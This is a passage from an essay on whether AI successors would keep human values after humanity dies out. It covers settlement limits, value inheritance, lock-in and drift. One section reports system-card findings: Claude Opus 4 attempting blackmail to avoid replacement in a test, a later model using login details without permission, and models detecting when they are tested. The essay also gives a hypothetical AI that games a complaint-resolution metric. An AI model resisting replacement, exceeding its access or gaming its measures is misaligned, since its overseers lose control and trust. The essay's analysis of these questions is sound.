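| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | All but the Local Group's 55 |

Machine successors could therefore take a million years to learn to build reliable probes and lose almost nothing, provided they survived that long.

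### How many lives

If ten billion people lived on the Earth at a time, each for a century, a billion more years would allow $10^{17}$ lives. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that our local supercluster, which has about $10^{13}$ stars, could hold $10^{23}$ biological people at once if ten billion lived around each star.

Bostrom's figure for digital minds is much larger. He supposes that the computers around one star could perform $10^{42}$ operations a second, and that a human mind needs $10^{17}$. Each star could then run $10^{25}$ minds, and the supercluster $10^{38}$. If those minds also lived for a century each, every century of delay would mean $10^{38}$ fewer lives. He has since estimated that everything within reach could support a total of about $10^{35}$ biological lives or $10^{58}$ digital ones.

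The number of stars comes from astronomy, but the computing power is a guess about technology that doesn't exist, and the total counts each running program as a life. A billionfold error wouldn't change the comparison with the Earth, but if such programs had no experiences, the number of digital lives would arguably be zero.

Bostrom argues that utilitarians, who want as much total welfare as possible, should try to make settlement as likely as possible rather than as early as possible, even though each century of delay would lose $10^{38}$ lives. Ord's figures support this, because a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than one part in five billion.

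### Why growth slows down

Exponential growth can't continue for long, even in space. At 1% a year, power use would rise from today's 20 terawatts to the Sun's total output in about 3,100 years, and to the Milky Way's about 2,500 years later. But light takes some 75,000 years to reach the far side of the Milky Way from here, so no civilisation could reach the stars fast enough to keep growing at that rate.

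Suppose, as Baum and colleagues do, that a civilisation already gets as much as it can out of every region it holds, and that it spreads outwards at a fixed top speed $v$. After $t$ years it fills a sphere of volume

$$V=\frac{4}{3}\pi v^3t^3$$

and its yearly growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{V}\frac{dV}{dt}=\frac{3}{t}$$

Even without rivals, the civilisation's percentage growth slows as it expands. Faster ships make it larger at any given date but don't raise this rate, which is 3% a year after 100 years, 0.3% after 1,000 and 0.0003% after a million. After 1,000 years of expansion the next doubling takes 260 years, and after a million it takes 260,000. Growth within the Milky Way, which is a fairly thin disc, would slow even more. Once the settled sphere was wider than the disc is thick, the civilisation could spread only sideways, and the rate would fall to about $2/t$, where $t$ is the number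 of years since expansion began.

Better technology could speed up growth for a while. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy, according to Ord. If machines could use that energy, they would get about 60 or more times as much as from starlight, or roughly six extra doublings.

Each region also has a carrying capacity, the largest civilisation its matter and energy can support. Baum and colleagues expect the older, central regions to reach this limit while the edge is still advancing. Most of the civilisation would then live in places that had stopped growing long ago. The civilisation could later shrink if regions used up their resources or spent them fighting each other.

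### Losing contact

A message takes hours to cross the Solar System and about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. A message sent between distant galaxies may never get a reply. Ord calculates that a ship leaving now at nearly the speed of light could go out 8.2 billion light years and still return, or send a signal home. That region contains about two billion galaxies. Machines could in principle settle about 18 billion more beyond it, but their signals from there would never reach the Earth.

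Neighbouring groups of galaxies could exchange messages hundreds of times before the expansion of the universe cut them off from each other. After about 150 billion years, light leaving the Local Group will no longer be able to reach any other group. Each group will then be isolated, with trillions of years still ahead of it. Wars and faulty designs could no longer spread between groups, but the groups could no longer help each other either.

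These limits all depend on dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, staying constant. Since 2024, a large galaxy survey called DESI has produced inconclusive evidence that it may be weakening. If it weakened enough to stop the acceleration, there might be no fixed limit on how many galaxies machines could reach, and settled regions might never lose contact with each other. If it grew stronger, the expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and machines might have much less time than they would otherwise have using energy from stars.

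## Would the machines' goals come from people?

Almost any goal that machine successors had would come from people in some sense, because people designed the first machines, set their targets and wrote the text they learned from. That doesn't guarantee that people would endorse the goal. For example, a company might train an AI to maximise the number of customer complaints it marks as resolved. The AI might then find that writing complaints itself and resolving them at once is quicker than helping customers. Normally a manager would notice and change the measure. If the AI ended up running a machine economy with no managers or customers left, it might surround other stars with computers to write and resolve more complaints. People would not have endorsed that goal, or the mining firm's target that ends up in force around another star, even though both came from people.

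Writers disagree about how much of what people would endorse might also be passed on to the machines, partly because they picture the handover very differently.

### Choosing an heir

People who saw extinction coming might build successors on purpose, a possibility the philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça consider in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024). They hold that human beings collectively have absolute intrinsic value, as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should try to avoid extinction. If extinction still seemed likely, they argue, we would have to decide which human characteristics an artificial successor should have.

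It is hard to decide which human values the machines should have. A faithful copy of humanity would include its cruelty. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, since some people are sociopaths and sadists. Most people would leave out sadism, but partiality towards one's own children is a harder case. Few parents would want to lose it, yet a machine that favoured its own copies in the same way might treat everything else very badly. Making the machines sentient and rational wouldn't ensure that they had good goals either, because a sentient, rational machine could still spend its life resolving imaginary complaints.

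Machines could also be bound too closely to human values. In a thought experiment by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, humans are aligned with ants, and in one version they never develop science. Conitzer does not conclude that AI should therefore be free, but machines bound to human values might miss things that neither they nor people could yet appreciate.

Jared Reser's "von Neumann's Ark" is an AI meant to preserve civilisation if people die out. In *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory*, Reser (2022) describes the kind of mind he intends for such machines. Its working memory holds a limited number of items. At each step it keeps most of them and replaces the rest with items related to the whole current set. For example, it might keep eight of ten items and add two new ones, so each thought overlaps with the last, as he believes human thoughts do.

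This design determines how one thought leads to another but not what the machine cares about, just as a nurse and a torturer both have working memory but very different values. Reser has a separate safety proposal, in which the AI can't continue thinking unless it turns its thoughts into pictures and text. People could inspect these and suspend the system if they found a hostile plan, but there would be no people on the Ark. Reser allows for other AIs to do the inspecting, but somebody would first have to get those AIs' values right.

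Storing human culture is easier than making a machine care about it. A machine could hold every book ever written without using any of them to decide what to do. *Why They Disagree* records the hope that AI-led missions could carry human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule. *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon* asks how to make a later civilisation interested in reconstructing people and their culture, which seems the right question.

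Yudkowsky and Soares give a grimmer example in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. An AI keeps a record of humanity and sells a copy to aliens, who use it to run digital humans for their own purposes. Those digital humans can then debate whether everyone really died.

Machines that outlast people would need some values of their own, because obedience would not be enough. *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* distinguishes getting AIs to do what people want from making AI development go well ethically. After the last person dies, an obedient machine would have nobody left to obey. It would have to follow old instructions or guess what the dead would have wanted, and it could do either badly.

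### Inheriting our culture

The economist Robin Hanson, who helped develop the model of grabby civilisations, thinks AIs are already literally our heirs. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* starts from the general theory of natural selection. If something tends to cause similar things to exist later, and those things share that tendency, they are its descendants. People can have descendants through culture as well as genes, and Hanson thinks culture has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years. AIs are now inheriting nearly all the culture they can, so by this definition they are our descendants.

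By his definition, if you kick a pebble into other pebbles, those pebbles are technically your descendants, though poor ones, because they share few features with you and soon stop. A novel you write is a better descendant if it moves other people to write similar novels. He thinks the descendants most worth supporting inherit a lot from you, need your help, do little harm to your other descendants and can spread widely, and that advanced AIs will probably fit this description unusually well.

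One reader replied that biologists use the word for genetic offspring, and that broadening its meaning doesn't give us a reason to care about AIs as we care about children. But even if we accept Hanson's definition, we can still ask what the AIs inherit.

Three machines could all inherit the human behaviour of returning a lost wallet, but do it for different reasons. The first cares about the owner, the second wants approval from whoever is watching, and the third has learned that decent characters in stories return lost wallets. While people are around, it might be very hard to tell these machines apart. Once people are gone, the first might still care about any other minds it met, the second would have no audience, and the third might go on acting out kindness with nobody there to benefit. The second machine's desire for approval is a human motive too, but most of us would not want it to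 guide machines in charge of a galaxy.

Children also learn by copying, but they start with brains and bodies much like their parents'. A toddler being taught to share already knows what it is like to be upset. An AI that learned the same lesson from text might have nothing similar to build on. Copying people's behaviour by a method other than DNA doesn't necessarily copy the motives behind it, even if Hanson is right that DNA is a temporary way of encoding behaviour.

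His account works best for parts of culture that consist entirely of behaviour. A machine that proves theorems by human methods has inherited human mathematics, whatever purpose the theorems serve. Successors could therefore inherit human language and engineering in full while pursuing a goal no human would choose.

### How good values could get lost

The orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Intelligence helps an agent find means to its ends, so it might help the complaint-resolving AI build better computers without giving it any reason to stop. Some philosophers disagree because they think there are moral truths that would motivate any sufficiently rational being. Even if the thesis is correct, it shows only that intelligent machines with terrible goals are possible. An argument that we would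 probably build them also needs claims about how AI development works.

Yudkowsky offered a reason for pessimism in *Value is Fragile* (2009). Human values have many parts, and he argued that losing just one could ruin nearly everything. In his example, an AI with all our values except a dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

Whether one missing value does that much damage depends on how the values combine. Suppose ten values are each scored from 0 to 1, and an AI achieves nine perfectly but ignores the tenth, which scores zero. The future is then worth 0.9 if its worth is the average of the scores, but zero if it is their product. Yudkowsky's argument works only if at least some values combine in something close to a product. He also has a good reason to expect the ignored value to score zero rather than, say, 0.6. An AI that cares about only nine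 values gains nothing by spending resources on the tenth, so it has a reason to take whatever resources the tenth was using.

Human cultures also differ in their values, and we seldom conclude that the lives of people in another culture are worthless. But those differences may be small compared with the differences between possible minds, and no culture has yet had the power to rebuild a galaxy to suit its values.

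Soares (2023), in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, denies that this view is prejudice against anything that isn't human. He would be delighted by a future full of strange minds having strange kinds of fun. In one of his parables, people meet the drones of an alien ant queen and assume that all sentient creatures must respect one another. The drones answer that such respect is a human peculiarity. Soares argues that caring about alien minds is one of our values, so we would have to instill it in an AI, as with any other value.

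Soares's second parable begins with an AI trained to predict text. It becomes superintelligent, kills everyone and spreads as fast as it can. It then fills galaxies with vaguely human-shaped puppets, whose performances satisfy drives it picked up in training. No two puppets produce the same utterance, and nobody is watching. The puppets derive from human text, so this is a very clear case of goals that come from people but that people don't endorse. Soares says he is stating his position rather than arguing for it at length.

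In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give an AI drives that happen to produce the behaviour its developers reward, but that produce quite different behaviour once the AI has more options. They add in a supplement that a machine can do human work without human motives. Chess programs win without feeling determined to, and an AI might do excellent science without curiosity. They argue that even an AI that loved interesting things would probably prefer to use our atoms for something other than people.

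This case seems weakest where it moves from "human values arose through many accidents" to "machines won't have them". A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* summarised Yudkowsky as giving aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and machine-learning systems roughly none. The commenter found this unconvincing because it assumes from the start that kindness is very rare. The only species we have seen build a technological civilisation is somewhat kind.

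### A little kindness

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that AIs could plausibly be at least somewhat nice to people, much as people are to animals. In *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, one contributor expects an AI built from a language model to start with roughly human levels of kindness, and points out that humans build nature reserves. Another expects competing AIs to remove any kindness from themselves because it would waste resources.

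After habitability loss there are no people to be nice to, but a weak concern for the sort of lives people valued might still matter enormously. It depends on whether the AI divides its resources. Say that it puts a weight $w$ on flourishing lives and $1-w$ on something pointless, and has resources $R$ to split between them. If each extra unit spent on either goal matters less than the one before, in the way that a logarithm describes, the AI maximises

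$$w\ln y+(1-w)\ln(R-y)$$

where $y$ is the amount it spends on flourishing. The best choice is $y=wR$. A weight of one in a thousand would secure one in a thousand of the Milky Way's stars, or about 100 million of them. But if returns don't diminish, and a unit of either goal costs the same, the AI should spend everything on whichever has the larger weight. Flourishing lives would then get nothing at all.

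Two machines could inherit the same small share of human concern, yet one would build 100 million inhabited systems and the other would build none.

### Successors we might be happy for

In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Christiano describes two ways a universe run by AI could be good. The AIs might share our preferences, or they might flourish on their own terms in a way we could be happy about. He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction.

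He doesn't think every AI would qualify. He thinks people who expect to be happy for whatever we build are comparing AI with children, and that it would be just as accurate to compare it with companies. In that case, we should picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some strange equivalent of profit.

In 2018 he guessed that good but unaligned successors might recover about a quarter of the value lost when alignment fails, though he thought more reflection could move the figure almost anywhere between nothing and nearly all of it. He sounded gloomier about the worst cases on the podcast AXRP in 2021, saying that the loss would be close to 100% if we failed at alignment as badly as possible. Even in that case, he thought the result would probably be a little better than a barren Earth.

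Christiano's most unusual argument concerns cooperation between civilisations that will never meet. It uses a deliberately implausible way of building an AI:

1. A civilisation simulates a planet like its own until intelligent life evolves there.
2. It checks whether the simulated people are "nice", meaning that in its position they would hand over control to others like themselves rather than risk extinction.
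3. If they pass, it shows them the real world and lets them take over.

This decision is generous, but it can also serve a civilisation's own values. If many civilisations reason alike, each can expect that others elsewhere in the universe are making the same decision about people like its own. A civilisation gives up control where it would probably have failed, and people with similar values gain control elsewhere.

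The check in the second step is essential. Take some invented odds. Each civilisation has a 50% chance of building an aligned AI, a 30% chance of realising that it can't and handing over instead, and a 20% chance of losing everything. If it hands over only to civilisations with the same policy and the same odds, the chance $g$ that control ends up with one that succeeds satisfies

$$g=0.5+0.3g$$

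which gives 71%. If it skips the check, and only one simulated civilisation in ten is suitable, the chance is about 52%, barely better than never handing over.

Critics doubt that anyone could carry out the check. You would need to predict what an alien society will do when it is making its own predictions about other societies. A full simulation would take more computing power than you have, so you would have to extrapolate from limited tests, and understanding aliens that well may be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano thinks that a civilisation able to rerun evolution could also test its candidates in a great many situations. Another problem is that the simulated people might work out that they are being tested.

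Values acquired in this way would hardly come from people. We would have built the simulation, but its inhabitants would have got their values from their own evolution and history.

Bostrom (2024) later proposed a broader version of the idea in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. He suggests that other powerful beings in the cosmos may have preferences or agreements that amount to norms, and that we may have reason to build an AI that respects them. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* describes a related appeal to a future superintelligence. The appeal is that the superintelligence should err on the side of preserving life on Earth, because it can't be sure that it isn't in a simulation or being watched by aliens, and preserving life would use very little of its resources.

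Arguments like these might persuade an AI that had inherited nothing good from us, if it cared about the consequences for its own goals. But they depend on guesses about beings nobody has observed, and on the AI accepting a disputed theory of rational choice. I put very little weight on them as a forecast of what machines will do.

### Would people have done any better?

Matthew Barnett questions whether human values deserve their place as the standard. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, begins with total utilitarianism, which counts everyone's welfare equally. From that point of view, it doesn't matter whether the satisfied preferences belong to people or machines, provided the machines count morally. (Whether they would be conscious is a large question of its own.)

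Barnett then argues that human control wouldn't be especially good by this standard. Few people are total utilitarians. When people breed other conscious creatures in large numbers, they do so mostly for food. They also like to leave wild places alone, even where a utilitarian might prefer data centres full of happy minds. Barnett expects that people with obedient AIs would spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families.

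He also doesn't expect unaligned AIs to be very alien. Their developers will probably train them largely on human data, so their preferences should resemble the preferences in that data without matching ours exactly. He accepts that an AI could learn our concepts without adopting our preferences, but he sees little reason to expect goals as bizarre as making paperclips. He thinks unaligned AIs could be more utilitarian than we are.

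Barnett compares this view with two others on which alignment is clearly valuable. Their force changes a good deal once people are gone.

| Moral view | Barnett's verdict on aligning AI with people | What it still asks of machines after people have died out |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Unclear, perhaps neutral | As much welfare as possible |
| Preserving the human species | Clearly valuable | At most, to rebuild people from stored biology |
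| Helping people alive now or soon | Clearly valuable | Nothing |

The impartial view matters more in this scenario than in most debates about AI, because the people alignment was meant to protect are already dead.

The best reply to Barnett is that doing good on purpose is usually far more effective than doing it by accident. Suppose an aligned civilisation used 1% of its resources to create good lives, and each unit produced a thousand times as much value as ordinary economic activity. Even if the other 99% went to selfish ordinary activity, the total value would be about eleven times what ordinary activity alone would produce. Some critics also expect people with long lives and great wealth to reflect more and become more altruistic. But a small altruistic minority of unaligned AIs could have the same effect, so the argument then depends on whether an aligned civilisation or a population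 of unaligned AIs is more likely to contain such a minority.

A reader of Barnett's essay objected that keeping people in control has option value, because they can decide later that machines would make worthy successors and hand over then, whereas a handover to unaligned AIs may be irreversible. Barnett replied that this keeps options open only if you already trust human values to choose well. That reply seems hasty, because someone who thinks human judgement is mediocre could still prefer to learn more before making an irreversible decision, though people can wait only as long as they survive.

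### What present models seem to value

Researchers can now at least ask AI models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models many pairs of outcomes and asked which they would choose. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the answers. In their model, the value of each outcome varies randomly around an average, and the chance of choosing $A$ over $B$ is

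$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is an outcome's average value, $\sigma^2$ measures how much that value varies, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. If $A$'s average is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks $A$ about 84% of the time. If the model prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$, and $C$ to $A$, no set of scores will fit its choices well.

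Larger models gave more consistent answers, and their choices fitted the scores better. The scores for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were higher for lives in Pakistan than for lives in China, and lowest for lives in the United States. This is another case where a preference came from people without their endorsement. Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted it, and it must have come from human text, human ratings or some interaction between them.

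These scores may not reveal much about behaviour, because a model that has to choose between two groups of strangers may produce a pattern that affects nothing else it does. Still, the results fit neither extreme very well. The models' preferences were recognisably about human concerns, as Barnett would expect, but almost no one would defend some of them.

Developers also publish the values they are aiming for. Under the constitution that Anthropic released in January 2026, its Claude models should be ethical and helpful, but give priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that use its models, then those from individual users. These documents give a good idea of what some people would endorse for an AI that works among people, but the companies didn't write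 them for a world in which every overseer, business and user had died.

A system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model, can show how far the model's behaviour departs from the developer's aims. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes a test in which the model read fictional emails saying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave it few other options. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports problems in a less contrived setting, coding work, where the model sometimes took risky steps without permission, such as using login details it had come across.

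Good test results are also hard to interpret, because models can often detect that they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations in one set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that awareness, misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

The developers of all these models chose what to train them on, looked for bad behaviour and retrained them when they found it. A model's good conduct is therefore partly due to its supervisors, so we can infer little from it about what the model would do without them. Even if a model passes all of 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000. An economy making a million similar decisions a day could then have 300 failures a day, with no people to notice them. Decisions on a lifeless Earth would also differ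 from the tests, so even this estimate might not apply.

The cause of habitability loss also affects which machines are left, and if the cause was AI itself, that would be strong evidence about the AI's values. Say that 70% of AI systems capable of causing such a disaster have values we would endorse, and that these have a 1% chance of causing it, while the rest have a 20% chance. Among the systems that did cause it, the share with endorsed values would be

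$$\frac{0.7\times0.01}{0.7\times0.01+0.3\times0.2}\approx10\%$$

The numbers are invented, but any estimate based on AI in general would be too optimistic for machines that had let everyone die.

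## Would inherited values last across millions of years and many star systems?

Human institutions rarely keep the same purposes for long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and religions that still read ancient scriptures have greatly changed what they ask of believers. Machines that left the Earth with values people would endorse might have to keep them for millions of years. They could lose those values through value drift, a gradual change in what an agent or institution pursues without any decision to change it. The alternative is lock-in, a state in which particular values or institutions stay the same for a very long time.

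Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any values, and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. They say little about how likely anyone is to do this. The same methods could also preserve bad values, such as those of an AI devoted to resolving imaginary complaints.

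### Keeping the record intact

Writing is a poor way to preserve values because readers can't ask a text questions. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, whose authors can't tell us what they would have thought about a new technology. They propose storing whole minds instead. One option is an emulation, a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain. Another is an AI that has talked at length with the people whose values it is meant to preserve and has learned how they would judge many difficult cases.

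A stored mind is a very long string of digits, so machines can protect it by keeping several copies, comparing them regularly and replacing any that differ from the majority. Suppose there are five copies, and each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, independently of the others. The vote is at risk only if at least three are corrupted at once:

$$P=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.01^{k}\,0.99^{5-k}\approx 0.00001$$

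Five copies can form ten different groups of three, and each group has about a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted together. A majority is therefore corrupted about once in 100,000 checks, or about ten times in a million years of yearly checks. Adding a few more copies solves this problem.

| Copies | Chance per check that most are corrupted | Expected failures in a million years of yearly checks |
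|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 300 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 0.3 |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 0.0004 |
| 15 | 1 in 1.7 trillion | 0.0000006 |

These figures are pessimistic in one way, because three copies with different errors wouldn't outvote two that still matched. But they depend heavily on the copies failing independently. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, the record will last about a million years on average, whether there are 15 copies or 15,000. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore keep the copies far apart, and eventually around different stars.

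Machines can protect their calculations in a similar way, by running each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common answer. To keep the overall risk of error constant, the number of repetitions per step needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with $10^{24}$ steps needs about twice as many repetitions per step as one with $10^{12}$.

Natural disasters seem manageable too. Ord estimates the risk of a natural disaster permanently ending human civilisation at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, machines would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Finnveden and colleagues expect them to do much better, because machines with nuclear power could outlast the darkness after a large impact or eruption.

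### When the words survive and the meaning changes

A machine can preserve an instruction perfectly and still come to apply it differently. One instruction that Finnveden and colleagues imagine is to ensure that a civilisation takes its decisions democratically. Thousands of years later, a digital citizen might make a million copies of itself the night before a vote. Error correction can confirm that the instruction still contains the word "democratically", but it can't determine whether all the copies get to vote.

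Experience could also change the machines' values. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so learning something new can alter those values. If AI values work like that, a machine that explores for centuries might come back with different ones.

Finnveden and colleagues propose several ways to address these problems. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. Since the briefing could bias the copy, the institution could start several copies, brief them differently and have them discuss the case. Machines doing routine work could try to predict what this process would recommend. Other machines could supervise them, test them in simulated emergencies, inspect their internal workings and reset them often.

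Resetting an AI to its original state would greatly reduce random drift. If a year of new experience has a one-in-10,000 chance of changing an AI's values, there is a 63% chance that they will change at least once in 10,000 years. If other machines restore the original every year, the chance that the AI's values differ from the original's at any given moment never exceeds one in 10,000. But the restored AI has forgotten everything it learned, and teaching it again exposes it to the same influences.

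Consulting several copies of a mind does not correct a mistake they all share. If five judges each have an independent 10% chance of misreading an instruction, the majority gets it wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the original mind misunderstood what its makers meant, every fresh copy will make the same mistake.

While people are alive, they can notice a mistake like this and object. Once they are gone, the stored minds are the only authority on what they meant, so the quality of those minds matters far more. The last people would have to create and question them before dying out. If infertility were the cause, they would have decades to do this. A plague might kill them too quickly, leaving only an AI trained for an unrelated job, such as running a warehouse.

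Emulations of people would help inherited values last. They might also count as surviving people, in which case humanity would not be entirely gone. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that people are partly selfish, so copies of one person could fight each other, each for its own happiness.

A cautious institution could also avoid difficult questions. It could keep its machines away from arguments that might change their values, stop all philosophy, or even halt technological progress so that new situations seldom arose. If it halted progress too early, it would never leave the Earth and would end when the Earth became uninhabitable for machines. Values are probably easiest to preserve in a civilisation that stays on Earth and learns nothing new. Partly for this reason, Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years.

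They are less sure about longer periods and about their methods for aligning machines and preventing drift. Leaving aside interference by aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they give this a probability of at least 20%.

Preserving the makers' values perfectly would also preserve their mistakes, and people seldom finish reflecting on their values. A specification written in 1700 might well have protected slavery for ever. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could be good to have an institution that resists all changes except those made through a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection. On a lifeless Earth, the machines would have to do the reflecting. If they decided after 5,000 years that wild asteroids had a right to be left alone, and had no makers left to consult, it would be hard to say whether they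 had made moral progress or drifted.

### Why nothing has lasted so far

Holden Karnofsky has argued in a series of essays that this century may be the most important in history, partly because advanced AI could lead to societies that stay the same for billions of years. But in *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his earlier discussion of this kind of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in his thinking about it.

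Karnofsky asks why powerful rulers who wanted to keep things as they were have always failed. They grew old and died, and new generations had other ideas. No government could watch everything, and droughts and shortages upset its plans. Many governments also wanted to improve things, which meant changing them. He thinks advanced technology could greatly weaken all these causes of change. Digital minds need not age, for example, and whoever controls the computers they run on can monitor them closely.

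It isn't clear how much ageing has mattered. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that the death of leaders was the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for only about four years longer. If that is right, making rulers immortal would not by itself do much to prevent ideological change.

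Karnofsky adds that a society that avoids lock-in has to keep avoiding it, whereas one that chooses lock-in for a few years may be stuck with it indefinitely. So, over a long enough time, lock-in looks likely. This depends on how often it fails. If an open society has a chance $a$ of locking itself in each year, and a locked-in society has a chance $b$ of breaking open, the long-run share of time spent locked in is

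$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

When $a$ is one in a thousand and $b$ is one in a million, the share is 99.9%. When both are one in a thousand, it is half, and the society keeps switching. Even in the first case, a society is unlikely to lock in the same values every time, so this makes lock-in in general more probable without making the lock-in of any particular set of values much more probable.

Karnofsky finds competition the hardest cause of change to remove, because a government with complete control of its own society can still be attacked by another. Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias* criticised him on this point. Karnofsky summarises the critique as a scenario in which population grows until almost everyone has to work nearly all the time to survive. He accepts that this could happen, but notes that it too would be a fairly predictable long-run future. Values would then have drifted far from their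 human origins and would be very hard to bring back.

### Copying errors

A self-replicating probe might lose its makers' values, or stop working, through copying errors. In an error catastrophe, each generation of machines is slightly worse than the one before, and worse machines make worse copies. If every generation worked 99% as well as its parent, quality would fall to 37% after 100 generations and to less than 1% after 500. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016), Kowald proposes error catastrophe as a reason we see no alien probes.

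Kowald accepts that engineers could prevent the problem, as living cells do, but argues that they would have no motive to build a perfect probe and that a rational designer would settle for low accuracy. That may be true of makers who only want to explore nearby stars, but it's much less plausible for makers who want their values to survive, because copying instructions accurately takes very few resources.

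In von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine, a badly made arm on the parent doesn't change the description that the child inherits. The probe can also check that description against a short digital fingerprint. With a 256-bit fingerprint, a random error has about one chance in $10^{77}$ of going unnoticed. Even if machines made $10^{40}$ copies, this check would almost certainly catch every random error, provided that the checking equipment worked and the machines kept using it.

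Another worry is that some probes might mutate into predators that take other probes apart for materials. Researchers have studied this with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for foxes and rabbits, and Duncan Forgan applied them to a network of star systems in 2019. In their simplest form,

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=aN-bNP,\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=cNP-dP$$

where $N$ is the number of ordinary probes, $P$ is the number of predators, and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are constants. Over the long run, the average number of ordinary probes is $d/c$. If they breed faster (a higher $a$), they just feed more predators. But the predators can't wipe them out in this model, because predators starve when prey becomes scarce.

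*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) likewise suggests that mutation wouldn't stop probes from spreading, though new predators could keep appearing. It also considers how a probe's design could make predators more likely. A probe has to recognise its own kind so that it doesn't eat them. If one system handles both feeding and recognition, a single mutation could damage both, so separate systems are safer. Probes could also be designed to destroy themselves if they have an error they can't repair, as damaged cells do, although in cells this sometimes fails and leads to cancer.

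Mutant probes that preyed on other probes would also have trouble catching them. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) points out that probes spread outwards at full speed and that a predator has the same top speed as its prey, so it could catch up only when the prey stopped. If a probe travels at 10% of the speed of light and stops for 50 years to build copies, a predator following it can make up five light years.

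Random errors seem the least serious threat to inherited values. They are easy to detect, and most would break a machine rather than give it a new purpose. Machines could change more by learning or by deliberately redesigning themselves, and error correction would then preserve those changes.

### Selection at the frontier

Natural selection requires individuals that differ, pass on their differences and succeed at different rates. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competing companies and armies already provide these conditions for AI. Bostrom had similarly warned in 2004 that, in the far future, beings that spend time on art, play or friendship could lose out to beings that devote everything to growth, even if hardly anyone wanted that result. Accurate copying wouldn't prevent this, because the competitors could differ from the start.

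Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what such selection might do in space. Colonists send out "seeds", each seed lands at a star and grows a colony, and the colony launches more seeds. If a colony launches $N$ seeds and it takes $A$ launches for one to survive, the number of new colonies it founds is

$$G=\frac{N}{A}$$

Hanson found that $G$ must equal one at the front. If it were higher, a colony could launch a little earlier or send its seeds a little faster and still replace itself, and its descendants would pull ahead and become the new front.

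For example, suppose a colony's launching capacity doubles every decade, starting from one seed, and only one seed in a thousand survives the trip to a star 100 light years away. After 100 years, a colony can launch about a thousand seeds, enough to found one new colony. If it waits 130 years, it can launch about eight thousand and found eight. The trip takes 200 years at half the speed of light, so a hasty line of colonies that launches after 100 years advances 100 light years every 300 years, while a patient line that waits 130 years takes 330. After 100,000 years, the hasty line is about 3,000 light years ahead and has taken the good sites before the patient colonists arrive.

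Hasty colonists gain this advantage whatever they value, so after many generations the front consists of colonists who behave as if only speed matters. They would also put a lot of resources into tougher seeds. In Hanson's model, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth only as much as a million seeds that are twice as penetrating. Colonists left behind would mostly hurry to catch up, leaving large quiet regions with many unused resources.

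Hanson says this result requires that the colonists' values vary or be able to change, and that each colony be free to act on its own. Nobody can be enforcing ownership of unclaimed stars, so whoever arrives first gets them. The race must also go on long enough for selection to work. He doesn't claim that these are the only reasonable assumptions.

### Can patient machines win the race?

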